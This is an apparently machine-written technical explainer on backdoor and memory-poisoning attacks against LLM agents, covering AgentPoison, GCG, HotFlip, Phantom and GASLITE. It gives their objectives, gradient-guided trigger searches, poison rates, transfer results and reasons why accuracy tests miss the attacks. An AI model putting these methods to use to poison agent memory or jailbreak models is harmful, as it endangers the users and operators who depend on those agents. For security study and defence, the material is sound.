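# Gradient-optimised backdoor triggers against LLM agents, and why detection struggles

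## What a backdoor in an LLM agent is

A backdoor in an LLM agent is a planted behaviour that stays hidden in ordinary use and appears when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, enters the agent's input. An LLM agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to take actions such as searching the web, writing to a database or steering a vehicle. Many agents also keep a memory of past experiences or facts, and for each new task they retrieve the records most similar to it. These records go into the model's prompt and shape its next action, so anyone who can write to the memory can influence what the agent does.

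Backdoors are older than LLM agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an image classifier that outputs a label of the attacker's choice whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. Most backdoors in language models come from tampering with training data, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025). But AgentPoison, an attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tried on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records, needs no training. The attacker plants a few records in the agent's memory, then uses gradients, which measure how a model's output shifts as its input changes, to find a short phrase that makes the agent retrieve those records.

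### One query through a driving agent

The driving agent in those experiments is Agent-Driver. *XLM for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a review of the field, lists its parts as a library of tools for perception and prediction, a memory, and a reasoning engine in which a language model works towards a decision step by step. The memory holds about 23,000 past experiences, each stored as a key that describes a situation and a value that gives the solution for it. Other driving agents have similar stores. In *AgentsCoDriver* (2024), every past scenario consists of an observation, the action taken and the reasoning behind it, and the developers wrote the first entries by hand. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) also reuses retrieved experience, for instance when estimating distances or driving in bad weather.

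Suppose the car nears a junction and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The agent writes the situation down as a text query. Its retriever then turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that similar texts lie close together. The keys in memory have embeddings too, from the same encoder, and the retriever compares them with the query's by cosine similarity:

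$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

Here $E(q)$ is the embedding of the query and $E(k)$ is the embedding of a key. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. For example, if embeddings had two numbers, a query at (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96, against a key at (4, 3), and 0 against a key at (4, −3). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

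The retriever returns the $K$ records with the highest scores. (Chen and colleagues write "minimum" here, evidently by mistake.) The agent puts these records into the prompt as worked examples, and the language model produces an action, $a=\mathrm{LLM}(q,\mathcal{E}_K(q,D))$, where $D$ is the memory and $\mathcal{E}_K(q,D)$ is the set of retrieved records. Agent-Driver also uses a language model to check the $K$ records and keep only the one most relevant to the situation. If the examples for pedestrians at kerbs end with the car slowing down, the model will probably decide to slow down too. It imitates the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. A trajectory planner then turns the decision into a path for the car.

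Up to the final action, this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before answering. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides RAG into a retrieval phase, which selects the documents, and a generation phase, in which the model writes its response from the query and those documents. An agent adds a loop. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a sequence of steps in which plans, retrieved records and tool results are added to the context for the next step, so one bad retrieval can affect every later step. In the paper's tests with a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted across steps in 78% of attacks on memory, compared with 44% of attacks on planning.

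### Trigger, payload and poisoned entry

Feng and colleagues define a backdoor attack as one in which an agent behaves normally without the trigger but carries out the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present. The trigger is whatever causes this change in behaviour. The payload is the planted content that leads the agent to the target action, and a poisoned entry is a record that the attacker has placed in the agent's memory to deliver the payload.

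In AgentPoison, the key of a poisoned entry is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted, and the value contains the payload, such as a sudden stop. When a live query contains the trigger, its embedding is close to those of the poisoned keys, so the agent retrieves the attacker's records as its $K$ nearest entries and the model tends to copy the manoeuvre in them. Without the trigger, the query's embedding is far from the poisoned keys, and the agent retrieves genuine experiences instead.

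A payload can be true. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine experiences in which stopping had been the right decision and added only the trigger to the description of the situation. An audit of these records for bad driving advice would find none, but the model may still associate the trigger with stopping.

### Three places for a backdoor

A backdoor can be stored in the language model's weights. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with a harmful action to the training data, and the model learns the pairing. Zhou and colleagues describe a common route in which an attacker uploads a poisoned dataset or an already compromised model, and developers download it and build on it. According to the summary in *AGENTQ* (2026), BadAgent is an attack of this kind on agents, and its backdoor responds to triggers in the user's input or in what the agent observes while it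 works.

The retriever's weights can also contain a backdoor. An attacker who trains or publishes an encoder could teach it to place triggered queries next to chosen records while treating all other text normally. The language model would be clean, and the chosen records might even be genuine ones that happen to end in the action the attacker wants. Taxonomies by stage of work, such as Feng and colleagues' division into planning, memory and tools, put both the retriever and the records under memory, but the two need different remedies. Replacing a compromised encoder with a clean copy removes a backdoor in its weights but leaves planted records in place.

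AgentPoison plants the backdoor in the agent's memory and leaves all model weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues added 20 poisoned entries to a driving agent's memory of 23,000, a poison rate of about 0.09%. They assume the attacker has partial access to the memory, which is plausible if a third party hosts it or if its contents come from pages anyone can edit. Scanning the language model would not reveal the backdoor, and a newer model would be given the same poisoned entries. Deleting the entries would end the attack, but a defender would first have to identify them.

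### Neighbouring attacks and some hard cases

Four other kinds of attack resemble backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. An adversarial example is an input modified to make a deployed model misbehave. Both exploit weaknesses the model already has, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything beforehand. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party. It is indirect when the text comes from a resource the attacker controls, such as a web page, rather than from the user. Poisoning without a trigger corrupts data so that the system performs worse in general or on particular inputs.

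A backdoor needs both compromised weights or memory and a trigger phrase. Two tests distinguish it from other attacks in most cases. If the suspicious phrase still causes harm with clean weights and a clean memory, it is a jailbreak or an adversarial example. If the compromised system still causes harm without the phrase, the attack is either poisoning without a trigger or an injection that works on everyone who encounters it.

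AgentPoison does not fit neatly into these categories. Its trigger is an adversarial example against the retriever, since it is text computed to push an embedding where the attacker wants it. Its poisoned entries reach the model through a resource the attacker controls, as in indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues restrict "poisoning" to the training stage and classify control over a knowledge base in use as "resource control", so by their definition AgentPoison is not a poisoning attack. An attack can be both a backdoor and a prompt injection, because the first term describes how the compromised system behaves and the second describes how hostile text gets in.

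A false record about a rare topic is harder to classify. An attacker might add a single entry about tram crossings to the driving agent's memory, with a dangerous manoeuvre as its solution and no odd phrase. Only queries about tram crossings would retrieve it, so the word "tram" would act as a trigger. Zhou and colleagues include topics among their semantic triggers, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one memory attack, InjecMEM, as conditioned on a topic. But the tram record differs from a computed phrase in two ways. An attacker can add a computed phrase to a description of any situation and get a different action for the same road, whereas removing the tram from a question about trams changes the question itself. The agent would also give bad advice about trams to everyone, so a test with enough tram crossings would reveal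 the fault.

Vassilev and colleagues require that a trigger be rare in normal operation, because a common one would degrade the system's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. By that standard, the tram record is a backdoor if the agent rarely encounters trams, but plain poisoning if it encounters them often. The same reasoning applies to MemoryGraft, an attack that Lin and colleagues label trigger-free. It plants poisoned accounts of past "successful" procedures for the agent to imitate. Similarity search retrieves these records for some queries and not others, but they resemble normal work closely enough that ordinary tasks can activate them.

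### The attacker's two goals

Chen and colleagues state what the attacker wants as two quantities to maximise. Let $x$ be the trigger, $q\oplus x$ a query with the trigger inserted at any position, $D'$ the memory after poisoning, $a_m$ the target action and $a_b$ the normal action for the query. Over queries drawn from ordinary use, the attacker wants both of these probabilities to be high:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q\oplus x,\ \mathcal{E}_K(q\oplus x,D'))=a_m\big]$$

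$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q,\ \mathcal{E}_K(q,D'))=a_b\big]$$

An attacker who plants a backdoor in an LLM agent wants a high probability that the agent takes the target action when a query contains the trigger, and a high probability that it acts normally on all other queries. An attacker who cared only about the first could flood the agent's memory with bad records, but the agent would soon become useless and prompt an investigation.

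An average accuracy test mostly measures how the agent performs without the trigger. If a share $p$ of the test queries contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is $(1-p)A+pB$, where $A$ is the accuracy on queries without the trigger and $B$ is the accuracy on queries with it. When $p$ is tiny, even $B=0$ barely changes the total. If a trigger phrase appears once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing it, and a single failure would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. A larger test set drawn from the same ordinary traffic helps very little, because the trigger is just as rare in it.

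The remaining signal is small for the driving agent. With GPT-3.5 and a retriever trained by contrastive learning (training that pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart), its benign accuracy on a test of 250 situations was 91.6% before the attack and 91.1% after it. The difference is about one situation, well inside the sampling error of nearly two points. An older retrieval attack that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison lowered accuracy to 86.8%, a drop that a developer with a clean baseline might well notice. Testing on triggered queries would expose AgentPoison at once, but the tester does not know the trigger. The driving agent's trigger is six tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $7\times10^{26}$ strings of that length, so blind guessing is hopeless even if many near variants also work.

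### Four measures

Chen and colleagues report four percentages.

- Retrieval success is the share of triggered queries for which all the retrieved records are poisoned. The rule is strict for a reason: Agent-Driver picks one record out of those it retrieves, and one genuine record among them could be enough to save it. Elsewhere in the paper a formula asks only that at least one retrieved record be poisoned, which would give higher figures.
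- Action success given retrieval is the share of those successful retrievals after which the model outputs the target action.
- End-to-end success is the share of triggered queries that end in the harm itself. For the driving agent this means a planned path that departs from the correct one by more than a set threshold over the next three seconds; for the health-record agent, a command that deletes data; for the question-answering agent, a wrong or unhelpful answer.
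- Benign accuracy is the share of correct actions on queries without the trigger.

The third can be far from the product of the first two, as it is in three of the settings that Chen and colleagues tested, all with a contrastively trained retriever. The product column is calculated from their figures.

| Agent and language model | Retrieval success | Action success given retrieval | Product | End-to-end success | Benign accuracy |
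|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 91.1% |
| Health records, GPT-3.5 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 58.3% | 72.9% |
| Question answering, Llama 3 | 58.4% | 22.5% | 13.1% | 72.3% | 47.5% |

For the driving agent, the product and the end-to-end figure are nearly equal. The health-record agent almost always said it would delete a patient's data, but the delete command followed in only 58.3% of cases, so something stopped many of the deletions between the plan and the database. For the agent in the last row, the end-to-end figure is 72.3%, although the backdoor's own path accounts for only about 13% of queries. Much of the 72.3% is probably ordinary error, because this agent answers more than half of its questions wrongly even without a trigger, and wrong answers count as harm.

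Some of the literature already confuses these measures. The abstract of AgentPoison reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the average retrieval success of 81.2%; average end-to-end success was 62.6%. Lin and colleagues repeat the 80% as the attack's success rate in their survey, although they warn that the rates in their table use each study's own denominator and are not directly comparable. For InjecMEM, they report 76.6% success once the poisoned record has been retrieved, but 35.6% for retrieval and success together. The definition of accuracy also varies between papers. Feng and colleagues use ACC for accuracy under attack, computed on triggered runs, whereas Chen and colleagues use it for accuracy on queries without a trigger.

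## How gradients guide a search over words

An attacker can score any candidate trigger by running a model on queries that contain it. The model may be the victim's own or a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect and uses in its place. The score is a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The difficulty is the number of candidates. Changing one token of a six-token trigger gives about 180,000 options, since each of the six positions could hold any of 30,000 tokens, and a good trigger usually takes many such changes. Gradients cut these options down to a few hundred worth testing.

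### Small steps and whole words

Before a language model or a retriever processes a text, it looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a word vector, a fixed list of numbers for that token. (The encoder computes the embedding of the whole text from these word vectors.) The gradient of the loss with respect to a word vector shows how the loss would change if each number in the vector changed slightly. An attacker can use such a gradient directly on a photograph by making some pixels a little darker, but can't adjust a word in the same way. If the attacker slightly changes the vector for "kerb", the result normally doesn't correspond to any word.

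One workaround is to follow the gradient anyway and then round to real tokens, but rounding can undo the progress made by the continuous steps. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, tried taking a small step and then choosing the token with the nearest vector, but this converged more slowly than the method described below. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested two other methods that turn the choice of tokens into a continuous problem, PEZ and GBDA. Neither method made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output any of 100 harmful strings exactly.

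### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the tokens whole and used the gradient only to predict what a swap would do. Let $e$ be the current word vector, $e'$ the vector of a possible replacement and $L$ the loss. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

$$L(e')\approx L(e)+\nabla_e L\cdot(e'-e)$$

The predicted change in loss is therefore the gradient multiplied by the difference between the new and old word vectors. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same thing with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ removes the 1 at $a$ and puts a 1 at $b$, so the predicted change is

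$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_a}$$

where $o$ is the one-hot vector. The two versions agree because $\partial L/\partial o_b=\nabla_e L\cdot e_b$, with $e_b$ the word vector of $b$. HotFlip's goal was to make a classifier fail, so it looked for the swap with the largest predicted increase in loss. A trigger search measures the loss against the attacker's target and looks for the largest decrease.

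This saves a lot of computation, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position, and each prediction then requires only a dot product.

Suppose the loss is 5, the gradient is (2, −1) and the current word vector is (0, 0). Candidate A has the vector (−1, 1) and candidate B has (−0.5, 0). Their predicted losses are

$$5+(2)(-1)+(-1)(1)=2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5+(2)(-0.5)+(-1)(0)=4$$

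Judged by the estimate alone, A is much better than B. Suppose the attacker then runs the model with each word in place and finds true losses of 4.6 for A and 4.1 for B. The estimate was off by 2.6 for A but only 0.1 for B. A tangent approximates a curve well near the point where they touch, and A is nearly three times as far from the current word as B. Word vectors are generally far enough apart for this to matter.

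Later methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one. In the example, a shortlist of one would have contained only A, and the attacker would have missed B. Wallace and colleagues found that checking more candidates at each position greatly improved their attack on a film review classifier.

### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip had no exact check. It added up the predicted changes over a sequence of swaps, computing a new gradient after each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a news classifier that reads text character by character, changing up to 10% of the characters in each article. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only wrong answers given with 90% confidence. Swapping words was much harder. Under rules meant to preserve a sentence's meaning, HotFlip found successful changes of one or two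 words for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

A trigger avoids this problem because it adds words and leaves the original text unchanged. Wallace and colleagues used triggers in 2019 and also required the same few words to work in front of any input. Their search starts from a phrase such as "the" repeated several times, shortlists replacements for each position and scores them by the true loss on a batch of texts. Adding one word in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%.

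*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search for a harmless purpose, to find out what a language model has already learned. It searches for words that make the model fill in a blank correctly. With these words added, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly without further training, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. AutoPrompt draws up its shortlist on one batch of examples and checks it on another, so a swap that happens to suit only the first batch is less likely to be kept.

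Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) applied the search to chat models that refuse harmful requests. The loss is the negative log-probability of a reply that begins by agreeing to the request, and the trigger is a 20-token suffix. At each step, GCG shortlists 256 replacements for every position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

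Unlike GCG, AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of model runs, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce 88% of the target harmful strings exactly, and AutoPrompt only 25%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. Some positions probably have no good replacement at a given step, so a method that commits to one of them wastes that step. GCG's advantage disappeared on an easier task, where a single suffix from either method got Vicuna to comply with 98% of harmful requests that the search had not used.

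HotFlip's estimate is still in use. *AgentPoison* (Chen and colleagues) uses it inside a beam search, and *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it against agents that rewrite what they are told before storing it. The six searches differ mainly in which swaps they consider and how many versions of the text they keep at each step.

| Search | Source | Swaps considered in one step | Versions kept |
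|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Any position, by estimate only | 10 |
| Universal triggers | Wallace and colleagues | Each position, from left to right | About 5 |
| AutoPrompt | Shin and colleagues | One position | 1 |
| GCG | Zou and colleagues | A random sample over all positions | 1 |
| AgentPoison | Chen and colleagues | One random position per version | Several |
| MemPoison | Wang and colleagues | Each position in turn | 1 |

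### Keeping one version or several

A search that keeps a single version takes the best swap at each step and discards the rest. In the example above, it would continue from B, with a loss of 4.1. But the effect of a swap depends on the other words in the trigger. Suppose the best second swap after B lowers the loss to 3.9, while a second swap after A lowers it to 2.5. A search that had dropped A would miss the version with the lower loss.

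Beam search keeps the best $b$ versions, extends each with its own shortlist of replacements, and cuts the pool back to $b$. In one setting that Wallace and colleagues describe, the search keeps five versions and tries 20 replacements for each, so it scores 100 triggers and discards 95. The computation grows in proportion to $b$ but is still much less than a search without gradients would need. With ten versions and ten changes, HotFlip takes on the order of 100 forward passes and as many backward ones. Without gradients, the same search would have to check every possible change, which would take 1.4 million forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

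The benefit of keeping several versions depends on the task. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that keeping only one was less effective, especially when the classifier had to be confident in its mistake. Wallace and colleagues found that a beam substantially improved attacks on reading-comprehension models but barely helped against text classifiers. They also restarted the search from several random phrases and reached a similar loss each time, which suggests that many good triggers exist. If so, discarding one promising version matters little, which may be why GCG does well keeping only one.

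### One trigger for many queries

The attacker rarely knows which query will carry the trigger. A phrase computed for one description of a junction might fail on the next. The search therefore minimises the average loss over a sample of $n$ queries:

$$\min_x\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(q_i\oplus x)$$

As before, $q_i\oplus x$ is a query with the trigger $x$ inserted. The gradient is also averaged over the queries. A swap that lowers the loss by 3 on one query but raises it by 0.5 on nine others makes the average worse, so the search rejects it. Wallace and colleagues point out that once such a trigger exists, its user needs no access to the model's parameters and can share the trigger with others.

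The search takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to test every candidate on every query in the sample. With 512 candidates and 500 steps, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes for one prompt. For the 25 prompts in the universal version, the total could reach 6.4 million. Zou and colleagues reduce this by starting with one prompt and adding the next only when the suffix works on the earlier ones, which also gave better results than using all 25 from the start. They also limit the length of each prompt's gradient so that none dominates the average. An attack on a retriever takes less computation per pass because the model is smaller. DPR, one of the retrievers in the AgentPoison experiments, uses an encoder of about 110 million parameters, roughly a sixtieth of the size of Vicuna-7B.

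The attack on Llama 2 succeeded more often when the search averaged over many requests. Suffixes computed for one request at a time worked on 56% of requests, while a single suffix computed for 25 requests worked on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones. Perhaps the average over many prompts is a smoother function, on which the gradient's predictions are more reliable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

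### Why the result is often gibberish

The losses for GCG and universal triggers do not reward grammar. Only a tiny fraction of token sequences are sentences, so the sequence with the lowest loss is very unlikely to be one. Swapping one token at a time makes a fluent result even less likely. Getting from one fluent phrase to another often requires changing several words together, and the half-changed phrases in between make no sense. Because only the loss guides the search, nothing steers it from these phrases back to fluent text.

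Wallace and colleagues called their triggers for the language model GPT-2 nonsensical. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes earlier triggers of this kind as ungrammatical and easy to detect with simple heuristics. But some of the words make sense. Triggers for "why" questions contained "because", and a single ordinary word was often enough against models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These words were strongly associated with particular answers in the models' training data, so the search had found a shortcut the models had already learned.

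An attacker who wants readable text can add a requirement for it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people. AgentPoison's objective includes a term that favours fluent text. When Chen and colleagues removed it, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) rose from 14.8 to 36.6 for triggered driving queries.

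### Other models

A gradient comes from one particular model, so the search can exploit quirks that no other model shares. Wallace and colleagues found that removing any token from their reading-comprehension triggers made them less effective against the model they were computed on. But shortening a trigger for "why" questions raised its success rate against a different model from 49.7% to 72.9%, so the removed tokens had evidently helped only against the first model. Computing a trigger on two copies of the source model, trained from different random starting points, improved transfer to other models for most types of question.

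Zou and colleagues sent suffixes computed on Vicuna models to commercial chatbots in 2023. The better of two suffixes worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. It never worked on Claude 2. Trying several suffixes and counting a success if any of them worked raised the rates to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which might explain why the OpenAI models were easier targets. In one run, transfer to other models improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, even though the loss on the source models did not get worse. All these chatbots are now several generations old, so the figures are no guide to current ones.

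For an agent with poisoned memory, the trigger may not have to transfer to the language model. The trigger is there to get the poisoned record retrieved, and the payload in that record can be plain prose that any model can understand. Wang and colleagues did not use the agent's language model in their search, yet when they ran the attack with seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, end-to-end success ranged from 82% to 95%. The models in this test only answered from retrieved records and did not decide what the agent stored. The trigger does have to match the retriever, and Wang and colleagues found good transfer between many, but not all, pairs of embedding models.

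### Searching without gradients

Gradient-free methods propose new text by other means, such as random changes or a language model's suggestions, and use only the scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with an attacker who queried the news classifier with random character changes, and HotFlip succeeded far more often. This shows that gradients beat random changes, but it is weaker evidence that they beat modern gradient-free methods, which make much better proposals.

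The AgentPoison experiments include two methods that search without gradients. AutoDAN is an evolutionary method that builds readable prompts from the best of the previous generation, and BadChain asks a language model to write the trigger. For the driving agent with GPT-3.5 and a contrastively trained retriever, Chen and colleagues report retrieval success of 57.6% for AutoDAN and 43.2% for BadChain. Of the two methods that use gradients, GCG reached only 18.5% and AgentPoison reached 80.0%. These results are weak evidence about search methods because the attacks had different objectives. GCG's loss covered only the agent's final action, whereas AutoDAN's score also rewarded the retrieval of poisoned records. GCG's low figure probably reflects its objective more than its use of gradients.

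A fair test would give each method the same loss, trigger length and number of model runs. Zou and colleagues came close to this when they compared GCG with AutoPrompt, but both methods use gradients. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) replaces what it calls "noisy gradient-based heuristics" with a generative diffusion model, and claims to achieve the highest success rates while producing readable text.

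Some attacks combine the two approaches. *White-to-Black* (2019) used HotFlip to produce examples for training a separate attack model, so it needed gradients only during preparation. MemPoison takes its gradient from a public model that recognises names, and uses it only to shortlist tokens that look like part of a name. Wang and colleagues run an embedding model on each candidate and compare the results to judge how well it would be retrieved. They used a local copy, but an attacker could in principle do the same just by sending texts to an embedding service and reading the vectors it returned.

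An attacker could find a very short trigger without using gradients. Chen and colleagues found that a one-token trigger reached 79% retrieval success for the driving agent. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a sample of 64 queries, testing every possible one-token trigger takes 1.92 million passes through a small encoder, which a single graphics card can easily handle. Testing every two-token trigger would take 30,000 times as many passes.

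## Optimising text to be retrieved

An agent may hold thousands of records in its memory, but its language model sees only the few that the retriever ranks highest. A poisoned entry outside those few has no effect, however persuasive its payload. Let $s_K(q)$ be the similarity between a query $q$ and the $K$-th best genuine record. A single poisoned entry $p$ gets into the prompt only if

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)>s_K(q)$$

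The threshold varies by query and is high when the memory holds many relevant records. A payload in plain prose rarely reaches it. Wang and colleagues put such a payload, with no trigger, into three agents that stored everything word for word, and the retriever never ranked it first for a test query. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, added toxic statements to a search corpus and tried 50 unrelated queries on nine retrievers, but the statements never reached the top ten.

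Text computed to control a model's output may also fail to be retrieved. GCG's loss doesn't reward closeness to a query, so its suffix can move a record's embedding away from the queries as easily as towards them. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues (2024) that gets around this by placing a computed string inside the passage that best answers a known question, so that the retriever returns both together.

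An attack text must be retrieved to work, but retrieval alone is not enough. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran 13 attacks on several question-answering datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, AgentPoison's texts had a perfect retrieval score, but the model still answered every question correctly and never gave the refusal the attack was meant to cause.

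### Passages close to many queries

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong et al., 2023) introduced corpus poisoning, an early attempt to optimise text for retrieval. As Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the method, the attacker collects a sample of queries and clusters their embeddings. The attacker then uses a HotFlip search to build one passage per cluster, maximising its total similarity to the queries in that cluster. The attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks an ordinary question may get one of these passages in the results.

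A bit of geometry shows why the attacker needs many passages. Suppose $n$ queries have embeddings of length 1, and every pair of them has cosine similarity $c$. The best position for a single passage is in the direction of their average, where its similarity to each query is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

If the queries have nothing in common, $c$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{n}$. One passage can have a similarity of 0.71 to each of two queries, but only 0.5 to each of four and 0.1 to each of a hundred. A genuine record about the right topic easily exceeds 0.1, so the attacker has to split the queries into groups of similar ones and optimise a passage for each group.

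Ben-Tov and Sharif reran corpus poisoning on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. With 100 poisoned passages, the attack reached the top ten results for at most 5% of about 7,000 varied queries on any of the nine retrievers. It did better on Natural Questions, a smaller collection, where it reached the top ten for up to 25% of queries on one retriever.

Success on this scale also harms ordinary retrieval. Each poisoned passage in a list of ten displaces a genuine one, even for users the attacker isn't targeting. That may suit someone who wants to vandalise a search engine, but it defeats the purpose of a backdoor. The damage can be large in an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues tested MINJA, an attack that plants handwritten records without separating them from genuine ones in embedding space. A personal assistant agent's benign accuracy fell from 93%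 to 46% because normal queries also retrieved the planted records.

### Phantom: one passage for one word

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) adds a trigger, which corpus poisoning lacks. The attacker chooses a natural trigger, such as the name of a person or brand, and the retriever should return the poisoned passage only when a query contains it. Users will type such a name anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to influence their queries. The attack is meant to need only one poisoned document, which the attacker could email to someone whose RAG system reads local files or publish on a website that the system draws on.

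The passage has three parts: a string for the retriever, a string for the language model, and a command that states what the model should do. Repeating the trigger many times is the obvious choice for the retriever string, but when Chaudhari and colleagues tried this, the passage never appeared among the retrieved ones. They therefore computed the string in a first stage of optimisation. They took $n$ queries $q_i$ without the trigger, made a second copy of each with the trigger $t$ added, and minimised

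$$L_{\mathrm{ret}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(p,q_i)-\mathrm{sim}(p,q_i\oplus t)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the passage $p$ moves away from the plain queries or towards the triggered ones. If the passage has a similarity of 0.4 to a plain query and 0.7 to the triggered copy, that pair contributes −0.3. If both similarities are 0.7, the pair contributes 0. The loss depends only on this difference, not on the threshold $s_K(q)$, so a passage with similarities of 0.1 and 0.5 would have a better loss of −0.4 but could still rank below genuine records at 0.6.

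The second stage computes the string for the language model. It uses GCG's loss, with the attacker's chosen opening words as the target, and sums it over several triggered queries, each with its retrieved passages. The search is a variant of GCG that changes several tokens at once and halves their number after each step, down to a minimum of two. Chaudhari and colleagues report that this needs as few as 4 to 16 steps. They have to insert this string after the retriever string is set, so it could shift the passage's embedding away from where the first stage put it.

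Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack with three retrievers, thirteen triggers and seven language models, from the small Gemma-2B to GPT-4. Their goals included making the models refuse to answer, give biased opinions and leak retrieved passages. They report that attacks computed on open models transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also got biased answers and leaked passages from Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about the user's local files, without knowing which retriever or language model it used.

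Phantom did much worse in an independent benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It never caused a refusal on any of the five standard datasets, and its retrieval score was zero, so it failed at retrieval and the second stage hardly mattered. BadRAG, another attack with a natural trigger, caused refusals on 35% of queries on Natural Questions and on none on BoolQ or SQuAD. The cause of Phantom's failure is unclear. Phantom may have failed because it starts its optimisation from mask tokens, special placeholders that a system may not recognise once the passage is saved as ordinary text. A different choice of triggers or retriever could also explain the zero score. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, Phantom is evidence that a conditional objective can work, but weaker evidence that it works reliably.

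### GASLITE: aiming at an average

GASLITE, the attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif, has no trigger in the query either. It starts from a payload that the attacker wants people or models to read, and appends a computed suffix of 100 tokens that gets the passage retrieved. The attacker has white-box access to the retriever but cannot read the corpus. The ideal objective is the probability that at least one poisoned passage reaches the top $K$ for a query $q$ from the targeted kind $\mathcal{Q}$:

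$$\max_{P}\ \Pr_{q\sim \mathcal{Q}}\big[\exists\, p\in P:\ \mathrm{sim}(q,p)>s_K(q)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of poisoned passages, limited to a fixed budget. The attacker can't calculate this probability, because the thresholds depend on the unseen corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore drop the thresholds, take one passage at a time and maximise its total similarity to a sample of $n$ queries. Similarity is a dot product here, so the sum collapses into a single term:

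$$\max_{p}\ \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(q_i)\Big)\cdot E(p)$$

The attacker averages the query embeddings once and then searches for text whose embedding matches the average, so testing a candidate takes the same amount of computation however many queries there are. This does not work for a trigger inserted into the query, as in AgentPoison, because every change to the trigger changes the query's embedding. The objective ignores the retrieval thresholds, so a passage can have a high average similarity and still fall just short of the threshold for every query. During the search, however, the share of queries with the passage in the top ten rose along with the objective.

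When the attacker can insert several passages, GASLITE clusters the queries, as corpus poisoning does, and runs one search per cluster. Finding the best way to divide the queries is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. K-means generally did best among the approximations tried.

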